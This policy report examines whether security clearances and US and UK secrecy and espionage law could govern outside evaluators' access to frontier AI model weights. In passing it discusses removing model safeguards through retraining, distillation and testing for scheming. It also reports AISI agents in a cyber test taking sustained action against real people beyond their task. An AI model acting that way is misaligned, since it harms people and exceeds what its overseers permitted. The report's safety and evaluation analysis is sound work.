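# National security clearances as a model for access to frontier AI model weights

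## Model weights, outside evaluators and clearance systems

A national security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may receive secret information up to a set level. Governments built clearance systems to protect war plans, intelligence sources and weapons designs. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, now hold model weights that foreign intelligence services have strong reason to want. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Outside evaluators, people or organisations separate from the developer who test a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, sometimes need to work on the weights directly. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists security screening of evaluators' staff, and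 tiers of access that may depend on clearance, among the safeguards a developer could use.

### What weights are and why a theft is permanent

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a piece of text through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers the network multiplies by. A developer starts with random weights and adjusts them over a vast amount of text until the predictions are good. The finished weights give the model its abilities and, for a frontier model, take up terabytes of storage.

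*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on protecting the weights because they are the product of everything expensive about developing a model, including data, computing power and refinements of method. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these development costs and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. A skilled person might be able to infer the architecture, the fixed plan of the network, from the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

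A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repair or withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testing showed that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that case with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. That model has more than three million downloads a month, and OpenAI cannot reliably stop anyone from using or sharing existing copies. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which hinders casual users, but determined people can still find the file elsewhere, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

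Those examples concern weights that a company released on purpose. Theft has the same consequences and creates further risks. The stolen model would probably be more capable than any publicly available one, and the thief would face none of the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a developer. An intelligence service that obtained the weights would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

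Anyone who has the weights also controls the safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen a user's requests and the model's answers, and a person who runs the model on private hardware can leave them out. Others are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Casper and O'Brien's group conclude that enough retraining on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can at best make the process laborious. Thousands of altered text models with their safeguards disabled already exist.

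Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a partial exception, because the model never learns that material and a thief has less to unlock. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which such filtering resisted hostile retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. Results vary, though, and Casper and O'Brien's group point to a filtering attempt that proved ineffective on gpt-oss. Evaluators also usually start testing a model before anyone knows how much dangerous knowledge it has kept.

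As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier developer's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But weights have leaked. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. The LLaMA leak is especially relevant to outside evaluators because it followed Meta's distribution of the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure caused by human and technical errors and poor protection. Better vetting of the recipients might have helped, but when many people hold a copy, any one of them can leak it through carelessness or disloyalty.

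The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent tests. If that gap holds, a thief who steals a closed model's weights loses the advantage over the general public within months, whereas a government may guard a weapons design for decades. Model weights would therefore lose their value as secrets much faster than the information governments designed clearances to protect, although a thief could still do great harm with an unusually dangerous model in a few months.

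### Who tests models from outside, and for what

Developers test their own models extensively and see more of their systems than any outsider does. But they also have blind spots and face commercial pressure, so a small field of independent evaluators has developed. METR measures, among other things, how far a model can carry out substantial tasks on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to Irregular's summary, the study describes 38 distinct routes by which an attacker could reach a model's weights and grades defences against them in five security levels.

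Two of the best-known evaluators belong to governments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including searching for hidden malicious behaviour in the AI systems of rival states. Government status matters for clearances because the UK and US already run clearance systems, which a private evaluator would have to enter from outside.

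Outside evaluators run several kinds of tests. Some assess whether a model can help with a biological or chemical weapon or automate a cyberattack, and how much more a malicious person could do with the model than without it. Others look for deception or sabotage by the model, or try to break its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) found that when developers share non-public information with outsiders, the assessments deal mostly with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks and with deception. Governments already keep some information in these areas secret. An evaluator of nuclear risks may therefore handle two kinds of sensitive material, the model and the weapons knowledge needed to judge its answers.

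Until recently, most outside evaluation took place at the end of development, on a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this can be too late, because a company may use a model internally long before release and some of the worst failures could happen then. In September 2026 the leaders of frontier AI companies called for a slower pace of development, with "embedded" evaluators as the first step. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the companies committed to giving outsiders access like an employee's to training, testing and deployment. Apollo has an interest here because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also starts from that commitment. Access like an employee's need not include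 the weights, which many employees have no reason to handle, but it does put more outsiders nearer to them, which makes the choice of outsiders more pressing.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that counts AI risk among its main causes. A clearance could establish that an evaluator is unlikely to pass secrets to a foreign state, but it would do little to resolve disputes about whether the evaluator's conclusions are fair.

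Outside testing also carries risks that don't come from disloyal people. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have a real attacker's tools, and closer screening of staff would have done little to prevent the failure. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its remedies, which are tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests.

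### Querying a model, working on its weights and holding a copy

Researchers describe an evaluator's access with three terms from software testing.

| Access | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning |
| Grey-box | See some internal signals as well, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token |
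| White-box | Work with the weights and internals: read and alter the signals inside the network, and retrain the model at will |

Papers differ on where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats retraining as beyond ordinary grey-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies retraining on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, and redefining what the training rewards as white-box access. The 2026 paper also found that developers often give outsiders only black-box access.

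The term "white-box access" doesn't specify whether the evaluator can leave with the weights, which matters for security. In some cases the evaluator holds a copy, as the LLaMA researchers did, and the developer has to trust that person's computers and conduct from then on. In others, the weights stay on the developer's machines and the evaluator works on them there, on site or through a controlled connection. Casper and Kolt's group call a version of this "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. They say it permits every attack, retraining method and study of the internals that full white-box access permits. If that is right, an evaluator seldom needs to possess the weights to test them thoroughly.

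RAND's reasoning supports the same separation. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, but not terabytes of weights. Most people who use the weights never need to read them out in full, so a developer can put them behind interfaces that resist copying. Clearances, by contrast, developed around secrets that people can remember, which only their discretion can protect.

Charnock and Tlaie's group warn that an evaluator who can see a model's internal signals may be able to reconstruct parts of it, and in some conditions perhaps the weights. Even querying a model carries some risk, because an adversary can collect its answers in bulk and train an imitation on them, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as medium for querying and high for reading a model's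 internals. They describe these ratings as indicative only, and base them on published research, reported incidents and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

Evaluators also learn things that no interface can prevent them from taking away. Someone who has spent weeks breaking a model's safeguards remembers which methods worked and may have read the dangerous answers they produced. This knowledge is much more like an ordinary state secret than a file of weights is, and the evaluator's character matters more in protecting it.

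### The clearance system in outline

Clearance systems differ between countries but have similar components. Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as harmful to national security if disclosed, usually in grades such as Secret and Top Secret. A personnel clearance lets a person receive such information up to a set grade, after officials have investigated and assessed that person's background. Organisations need a facility clearance before they may hold classified work. The most sensitive intelligence material stays in specially accredited rooms or buildings, called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities) in the United States. Under the need-to-know rule, even a cleared person sees only what a particular task requires. A person who discloses classified information without authority can go to prison.

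Requiring clearances for outsiders who test dangerous AI models has clear appeal, because weights are valuable to hostile states, their loss is irreversible, and governments have long experience of deciding whom to trust with such assets. But it would be difficult to apply the system to weights, which belong to private companies and may not be classified by any government. It would also be difficult to apply it to evaluators, because many are academics or foreign citizens, and their value depends on their freedom to report what they find.

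In a hypothetical case, a US developer wants to know how much its unreleased model could contribute to building a weapon. It asks four outside evaluators to find out, using white-box access to remove the model's refusals and examine the capabilities they hide. The team consists of a US engineer who once held a clearance, a US postdoctoral researcher who has never held one, a British academic, and a Chinese citizen who works at a US university.

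## Whether secrecy law covers model weights

Security clearances govern access only to classified information, so they can control access to model weights only if a government can classify the weights. The US government generally cannot classify the weights of a model that a company trained with its own money, with an exception for nuclear information. UK law protects some private secrets from foreign states without classifying them.

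### What US officials may classify

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office publishes, still governs most classified information in the United States. An official may classify information only when four conditions all hold:

1. The official has written authority to classify, from the president, the vice president or a designated senior official.
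2. The government owns or controls the information, or it produced the information or had someone produce it.
3. The information belongs to one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, cryptology, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems, and weapons of mass destruction.
4. The official decides that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

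Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure would be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

An official could easily argue that the weights of a model able to attack computer networks satisfy the conditions on category and damage. The obstacle is the condition on ownership and control, which applies twice because the order also defines "information" as knowledge that the government owns, produces or controls. A private company's weights therefore do not fall under the order just because they are dangerous.

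The order does not define "control", which leaves some room for argument. Its 1995 predecessor defined the term as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information. On that reading, an agency doesn't control a company's weights merely because it regulates the company. A broader reading would let officials classify anything the government regulates, and Congress would then hardly have needed a separate law for privately discovered nuclear secrets. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that no agency has standing authority to classify private AI research and that Congress would have to grant it. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because they favour such a power, calling research classification a sound policy for restricting dangerous AI.

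The order has other limits that matter for AI. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, prevent embarrassment or conceal a violation of law, and they may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. They must also set a date or event for declassification. The default is ten years and the usual maximum is 25, which is a long time for model weights because freely downloadable models catch up so soon. But an official could choose an earlier event, such as the public release of a model with similar abilities.

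### Four cases

Different materials in an evaluation can have different legal status, even when they all concern one model.

| Material | Can US officials classify it under the order? |
|---|---|
| Weights trained with private money | No, unless the government comes to own or control them |
| A version tuned on classified data under a government contract | Yes |
| Results of a test that the government runs | Yes, if disclosure would damage national security |
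| An evaluator's own report from unclassified access | No, unless the evaluator worked for the government |

The developer in the hypothetical case wants four outsiders to work on its unreleased, privately trained model, whose weights are unclassified. Under Executive Order 13526, agencies must establish that a person needs access to classified information before they start clearance procedures. The order also defines need-to-know in terms of a lawful and authorised governmental function, and a test for a private developer is not one. The US postdoctoral researcher therefore could not obtain a clearance for this job alone. The developer might prefer the US engineer because of that engineer's former clearance, but that would be a hiring choice with no basis in secrecy law.

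*Executive Order 14409* (June 2026) requires agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, subject to requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The order's provisions on frontier models do not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. If this access includes a copy of the weights, an agency might argue that it controls the copy on its own machines and may classify it. It would be harder to extend that argument to the developer's original, which the company made for its own purposes and may soon sell access to.

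Officials can protect weights without classifying them. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the president issued a directive in June 2026 telling agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. The directive may lead to better security and more intelligence warnings, but it does not classify a company's weights.

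If a defence agency pays the developer to retrain its model on classified intelligence reports, the new weights meet the ownership condition because the company produced them for the government. The rules on derivative classification also apply. They require anyone who restates classified information, or generates it in a new form, to carry the original markings over to the new material, even if they have no authority to classify information themselves. A model that can repeat passages from the reports contains them in a new form.

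The law is less clear if the model has learned only a general skill from the reports, such as how to lay out an assessment. Nobody can reliably identify which numbers hold a particular fact, so a cautious agency would treat the whole file as classified. The developer's original model would remain unclassified. Evaluators of the tuned version would need the usual clearances, so the four outsiders could not start work on it together until they had them.

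When the government tests a model, it produces the results itself, and they may describe a system's capabilities or vulnerabilities, which is one of the classification order's categories. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to maintain a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, decides which models count as covered. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported in August that the evaluation standards remained classified. In October the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) notes that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

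A model's test score can be classified even when its weights are not. An employee who works on the weights every day might therefore need a clearance to learn how the model performed. Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to officials. An independent evaluator without a clearance could repeat the test only if officials released the method.

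**An evaluator's own report.** If the four outsiders work for the developer and find that the model gives useful help with a weapon, officials cannot classify the finding under the order, because the government neither produced nor commissioned it. The same finding could be classified if the team worked under a federal contract, licence or grant. A team member who believed it required classification would then have to protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which must decide within 30 days.

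Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items when the combination reveals something new and harmful. That rule could cover a government evaluator who assembles many harmless-looking answers into a weapons procedure. The ownership condition still applies, so the rule would not cover a private evaluator who did the same thing, unless the weapon was nuclear.

### Restricted Data and the Progressive case

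The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 establishes a separate category of secret information called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have declassified or removed from the category. Data can fall into the category even if the government doesn't own them and no official has marked them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory or a university. Executive Order 13526 leaves the regulation of Restricted Data to the Act.

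In 2001 the Department of Energy used this power to classify privately generated information about SILEX, an Australian company's method of enriching uranium with lasers. That remains the clearest precedent in the United States for making a company's own technical work secret.

In the best-known court case, the government sued in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees but had no access to classified documents. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it brought together concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together. Judge Robert Warren, in a federal district court in Wisconsin, granted a preliminary injunction. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information.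 The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article.

In *United States v. Progressive*, one trial judge applied the Act to a private writer and halted publication while the case continued. No appeal court decided whether the Constitution allows Congress to make privately derived knowledge secret from the moment it is created. No court decided how much new insight a person must add to public facts before the result becomes Restricted Data, and no one was convicted for writing the article.

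Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that if users can extract nuclear weapons information from a model's weights, the weights, or the part of them responsible, might be born secret. If the developer keeps the weights private and can filter the model's answers, perhaps only the answers containing that information would be. On this view, a model's legal status could depend on whether the developer publishes its weights, because someone who downloads them can remove the filters.

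White-box evaluators fall between the two situations. The developer may have an effective filter, but the evaluators' task is to remove it and test the model without it. If they obtain a correct account of weapons design, they may have created Restricted Data in an ordinary office, and showing it to a colleague may be a communication under the Act. They may not know they have done this, because people without access to the secret information often can't tell whether a plausible answer is correct. The case for using cleared people is strong for this narrow kind of test, whoever owns the model.

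Zhang and Henderson go further and see a high chance of liability for a developer whose model produces such information from public sources. That is less certain, because the main offences require intent to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or reason to believe the data will be used that way. Zhang and Henderson reply that Judge Warren largely inferred the reason to believe from the article's content, and that developers have themselves warned publicly about nuclear risks. But a judge deciding whether to pause publication applies a lower standard of proof than a criminal jury, and a developer that hired evaluators to find and prevent such outputs would have good evidence of an innocent purpose.

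### Invention secrecy and a possible statute for weights

The government can also keep private inventions secret through the patent system. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and issues a secrecy order forbidding the inventor to disclose the invention. Orders last up to a year, and the office can renew them repeatedly. An inventor who knowingly breaks one can go to prison for two years and lose the patent claim. Inventors can ask the government for compensation if an order causes them a loss.

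Patent secrecy orders will seldom apply to frontier weights. A developer has no reason to file terabytes of numbers with the patent office, and it can protect the weights as a trade secret without a patent. A secrecy order might cover a training method that a company tried to patent, but not one it kept to itself. Secrecy orders also provide no procedure for deciding which outside evaluators may work on a model.

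Congress could create a category like Restricted Data for model weights, but it would be difficult to define. Nuclear weapons information can be recognised by its subject, whereas the weights of a model that can design a pathogen look like those of one that can write poems. Congress could define the category by the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less. A test of dangerous abilities would follow the risk more closely. The NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model is an existing example, although it concerns only cyber abilities.

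If a test of a model's abilities determined whether its weights were secret, Congress would have to choose when secrecy began. If secrecy began only after the test, the people who ran the test would have had access to the weights before any secrecy rules applied. If secrecy began when the model was created, developers would have to treat every large model as secret until someone showed that it was safe, and foreign employees might lose access to their own work overnight. Congress would also have to give existing staff a lawful way to continue working.

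The statute would also have to state what becomes secret along with the weights. An altered version of a secret model should presumably remain secret. Harder cases include a small model trained on the original's answers, a record of the original's internal signals, and an evaluator's description of how its safeguards failed. The statute would also need to settle who may lift the secrecy, what happens once a comparable model is freely available, and whether the owner receives compensation for a product it can no longer sell.

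Ordinary rulemaking might be too slow for any of this. Mark and Scher write that the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, public comment takes 30 to 60 days (or up to 180 for a complex rule), and review of the final version can take up to 90 more. Getting permission to collect information from developers can take up to 208 days. They conclude that Congress would have to exempt the responsible agency from much of this procedure. The exemptions would let officials keep up with new models, but would also give evaluators and developers fewer chances to object to a bad definition.

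The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, limits what such a law could do. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine, unlike source code, which people use to express ideas to each other. Mark and Scher agree and add that nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. A competing essay, also in Lawfare, argues that language models have a strong claim to be pure speech because they are models of expressive activity. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and advises lawmakers to build speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

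Even if weights are not speech, an evaluator's findings almost certainly are. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the classification of AI research as a classic prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the public. A step-by-step recipe for a weapon might meet that standard, but a conclusion that a model's safeguards are poor probably would not. It would therefore be easier for Congress to make only the weights secret than to also cover what evaluators write about them.

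### Espionage and official-secrets offences

Classification matters partly because it carries criminal penalties, but not all of the main US offences depend on it. The table lists the main offences in the two countries.

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: 18 U.S.C. 793 | Gathering, passing on, wrongly keeping or losing national defence information | Depends on the conduct: from intent or reason to believe that the information will harm the US or help a foreign nation, through wilfulness, to gross negligence | 10 years |
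| US: 18 U.S.C. 794 | Delivering national defence information to a foreign government or its agents | Intent or reason to believe that it will harm the US or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in limited cases |
| US: 18 U.S.C. 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes or communications intelligence | Knowing and wilful disclosure | 10 years |
| US: 42 U.S.C. 2274 | Communicating Restricted Data | Intent to injure the US or secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Life |
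| US: 42 U.S.C. 2274, lesser offence | Communicating Restricted Data | Reason to believe that the data will be used for those ends | 10 years |
| US: 42 U.S.C. 2277 | Disclosure of Restricted Data by present or former officials, contractors or licensees | Knowing disclosure, with reason to believe that the data are Restricted Data | $12,500 fine |
| UK: Official Secrets Act 1989 | Disclosure of protected categories of information, mainly by officials and government contractors | Usually a defence if the person had no reason to know the nature of the information or the likely damage | 2 years |
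| UK: National Security Act 2023, section 1 | Obtaining or disclosing protected information in connection with a foreign power | A purpose that the person knows, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the UK | Life |
| UK: National Security Act 2023, section 2 | Obtaining or disclosing a trade secret in connection with a foreign power | The person knows, or ought to know, that the conduct is unauthorised | 14 years |

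Sections 793 and 794 descend from the Espionage Act of 1917, which is older than the modern classification system, and they refer to "national defense information" rather than classified information. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Mikhail Gorin, a Soviet citizen, and Hafis Salich, a naval intelligence employee who had sold Gorin reports about Japanese activities in the United States. The Court read "national defense" broadly, to cover the armed forces and related activities of national preparedness. It held that the statute was not too vague because the prosecution had to prove intent or reason to believe that the information would harm the country or help a foreign one.

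The Court added that someone who passes on information the government has published can hardly have that intent. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeal court reversed the espionage conviction of a defendant who had compiled reports on the US aircraft industry from public sources. The rule that national defence information must be closely held came from such cases. A classification marking helps a prosecutor prove that information was secret and that the defendant knew it, but it is not an element of the offence under section 793 or 794.

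A prosecutor could argue that a frontier model's weights relate to national defence, especially if the armed forces use the model or it can find flaws in military software. It is less clear that the weights are closely held in the required sense, because later courts have usually asked whether the *government* holds the information closely, and here only a company does. The government's growing efforts to protect frontier models would help the prosecutor, but no court appears to have convicted anyone under these sections for taking a company's privately trained weights.

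Section 798 applies only to classified information about codes and communications intelligence. Prosecutors do not have to prove intent to harm the country. The section could cover an evaluator who disclosed part of a classified test that drew on the NSA's methods, but it does not cover ordinary weights.

British law depends less on markings. The main offences in the Official Secrets Act 1989 apply to Crown servants, including civil servants, and government contractors who hold information because of their positions. The Act therefore covers staff of AISI, which is part of a government department. The protected categories are security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime. The crime category includes information whose disclosure leads to an offence, so it might cover a working method for making a model assist with a terrorist attack. For most people and categories,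 the prosecution must show that the disclosure was damaging, but members of the intelligence services commit an offence by disclosing anything about their work without authority. The Act has no public interest defence.

The National Security Act 2023 fits stolen weights more closely. Section 1 covers information to which access is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be restricted, to protect the safety or interests of the UK, even if the government does not own it. Section 2 covers trade secrets directly. Both sections apply only if the person acts for a foreign power or intends to benefit one. The Act gives private technology strong protection against foreign states without requiring everyone who handles it to hold a clearance.

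### A seller, a leaker and a lost laptop

Suppose an evaluator copies a private developer's weights and sells them to a foreign intelligence service. In the UK, this would be a nearly clear-cut offence under section 2 of the 2023 Act, and section 1 may also apply. In the United States, a charge under section 794 would depend on whether weights held only by a company are national defence information, which is untested. The charge would be much easier to prove if the weights had been tuned on classified data. Whether or not the weights are classified, US trade-secret law already allows up to 15 years in prison for theft that benefits a foreign government, and computer-crime law punishes unauthorised access to the machines that hold them. Classification would therefore mainly raise the seller's maximum sentence and simplify the proof.

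An evaluator might find that a model helps users plan a biological attack, learn that the developer intends to release it anyway, and tell a newspaper. If the evaluator worked for the developer and had unclassified access, US espionage law would be unlikely to apply, but the evaluator may have broken a secrecy agreement and could face a lawsuit. The UK's National Security Act 2023 would not normally apply either, because the evaluator has no connection with a foreign power.

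The outcome is very different if the finding comes from a classified government test. Under section 793, an evaluator commits an offence by wilfully giving national defence information to someone who isn't entitled to it. If the information is knowledge and not a document, the evaluator must also have had reason to believe that it could harm the United States or help a foreign nation for the disclosure to be an offence. A wish to warn the public is no defence. An AISI employee could face prosecution under the 1989 Act if the disclosure was damaging and fell into a protected category. Classifying evaluations would therefore change the legal position of someone who reveals a safety problem far more than that of someone who sells weights, who could already face a long sentence under other laws.

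A third evaluator leaves a laptop on a train. The laptop is unlikely to contain the full weights, but it may hold notes on how to defeat the safeguards, dangerous answers from the model or a password for remote access. Under section 793, someone who loses national defence information through gross negligence, or who knows of a loss and fails to report it promptly, can in principle go to prison for up to ten years. Under the UK's 1989 Act, officials and government contractors who fail to take reasonable care of protected documents can be imprisoned for up to three months. If the laptop holds only a private company's unclassified material, none of these offences is likely to apply, and the penalty comes from the evaluator's contract.

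### Whom the penalties deter

Severe maximum sentences deter less if prosecutions are rare. Mark and Scher explain that a trial over leaked secrets may require the government to declassify some of them as evidence, or to confirm publicly that the leaked material is genuine. Intelligence agencies weigh the harm from these disclosures against the benefit of a conviction, and often settle for administrative penalties such as dismissal or loss of access. The US government brought only a few leak prosecutions before 2009 and at least a dozen under President Obama, not all of which succeeded.

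Prosecutions for Restricted Data are even rarer. Mark and Scher cite Ben-Ami Kadish, a US citizen arrested in 2008 for passing documents to Israel, including some on nuclear weapons. They consider this a plain violation of the Atomic Energy Act, but prosecutors relied on other laws. Kadish pleaded guilty to a single conspiracy charge and paid a $50,000 fine without going to prison, a far lighter penalty than the maximum for disclosing nuclear secrets.

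Criminal penalties have the least effect on a foreign intelligence officer who directs a theft from abroad and will probably never appear in a US or British court. They have more effect on an insider the officer tries to recruit. An evaluator with a career, family and home in the country has much to lose from a long prison sentence. But a recruit who plans to leave for a country that won't extradite, or whose relatives are under threat there, may fear the foreign state more than the prosecutor.

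Research on crime generally finds that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Theft of model weights is hard to detect, because copying leaves the original in place and the buyer has every reason to keep quiet. Logging who accesses the weights and limiting how much data can leave the building may therefore deter theft more than adding ten years to the maximum sentence. These measures also make the weights harder to steal, which matters because a conviction does not recover them.

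Some people disclose secrets without expecting to profit, and those who act from conviction may have already accepted the risk of prison. Jack Teixeira, a US airman with a high-level clearance, had signed the usual secrecy agreements but shared secret documents about the war in Ukraine in online chat rooms, apparently without being paid by a foreign power. He pleaded guilty to Espionage Act charges. Katharine Gun, a British intelligence translator, admitted leaking a US request for help in spying on United Nations delegations before the Iraq war. Prosecutors dropped the case against her in 2004.

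Penalties affect carelessness only indirectly, because people do not lose laptops deliberately. The threat of liability can make organisations encrypt their machines and train their staff, but an employee who fears punishment may also delay reporting a loss while the developer could still cancel a stolen password.

Criminal penalties are most likely to deter conscientious professionals who intend to stay in the country and keep working in the field, but these people are also the least likely to sell a model. If such an evaluator is unsure whether a finding is classified, they have a strong incentive to say nothing about it, or to avoid the test that would produce it.

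## How people are cleared

A person in the United States cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. They need a sponsor, which is an agency or a company with classified work. The sponsor decides that the person needs classified information for a particular job, then asks the government to investigate them.

Sponsors have little freedom to request clearances before they are needed. SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, which Stanford University runs for the Energy Department, sets out the rules in its *DOE O 472.2A, Personnel Security Site Compliance Plan* (2023). A contractor may request a clearance only when it is essential to tasks in the contract. It may not do so to build up a pool of cleared employees or to prepare for classified work not yet specified. The stated reasons are to save public money and avoid needless intrusion into people's lives.

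A company also needs its own clearance before its staff can see anything classified. The industrial security rule in the Code of Federal Regulations allows a company to be cleared only to meet a legitimate need of the US government or a foreign government. An evaluation company whose only clients are AI developers has no such need, even if the models it tests are dangerous.

### From questionnaire to decision

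After a sponsor requests a clearance, the applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use, criminal record and some aspects of mental health. Lying on the form is a crime and a common reason for refusal. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which leads reform of federal vetting, describes a simpler form that will replace three the government has used for over 30 years. Only about 300 people submitted the new form between April and June 2026. Investigators sent back 2.9% of cases that quarter because of errors such as missing fingerprints, and these took an average of 12.5 days to resolve.

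The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Investigators check police, credit, employment and education records. For higher clearances, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as colleagues and neighbours.

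The depth of an investigation depends on its tier. The government is moving from five tiers to three, called Low, Moderate and High. A Moderate investigation supports a Secret clearance and a High investigation supports a Top Secret one. The FBI became the first agency to use the new standards in April 2026. Other agencies have until September 2027 to switch, so many applicants still go through the older Tier 3 investigation for Secret or Tier 5 investigation for Top Secret.

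An official called an adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance, using the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the clearance process. The guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology.

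Some of these guidelines are likely to cause problems for people who test AI models. The concerns and mitigating factors in the table come from *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues. The examples in the middle column are hypothetical.

| Guideline | What can count against an applicant | How it might arise for an evaluator | What can count in the applicant's favour |
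|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | Close contact with foreign citizens that could create pressure | A partner or long-standing co-author in a rival state | Much stronger ties to the United States; casual or infrequent contact |
| Personal conduct | Dishonesty, or breaking written agreements with an employer | Breaking a secrecy agreement to warn the public about a model | A minor or old incident; steps to address the problem |
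| Handling protected information | Storing or sharing sensitive material improperly | Keeping a developer's confidential test results on a personal laptop | Prompt reporting and no damage |
| Outside activities | Working or volunteering for a foreign government or organisation | Advising another country's AI institute | Giving up the activity when told it is a conflict |
| Information technology | Access to computer systems without permission | Probing a company's systems for flaws without its consent | A minor or unintentional breach, promptly corrected |

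The adjudicator applies a "whole person" test, weighing the good and bad information about the applicant's life. The directive lists nine factors, including how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time, whether they acted voluntarily, and how likely the conduct is to recur. Under the guidelines, no single problem automatically leads to refusal, but one can be enough. A separate law, the Bond Amendment, bars agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses drugs unlawfully. An adjudicator can also attach a warning to an approval, or conditions that manage a specific risk.

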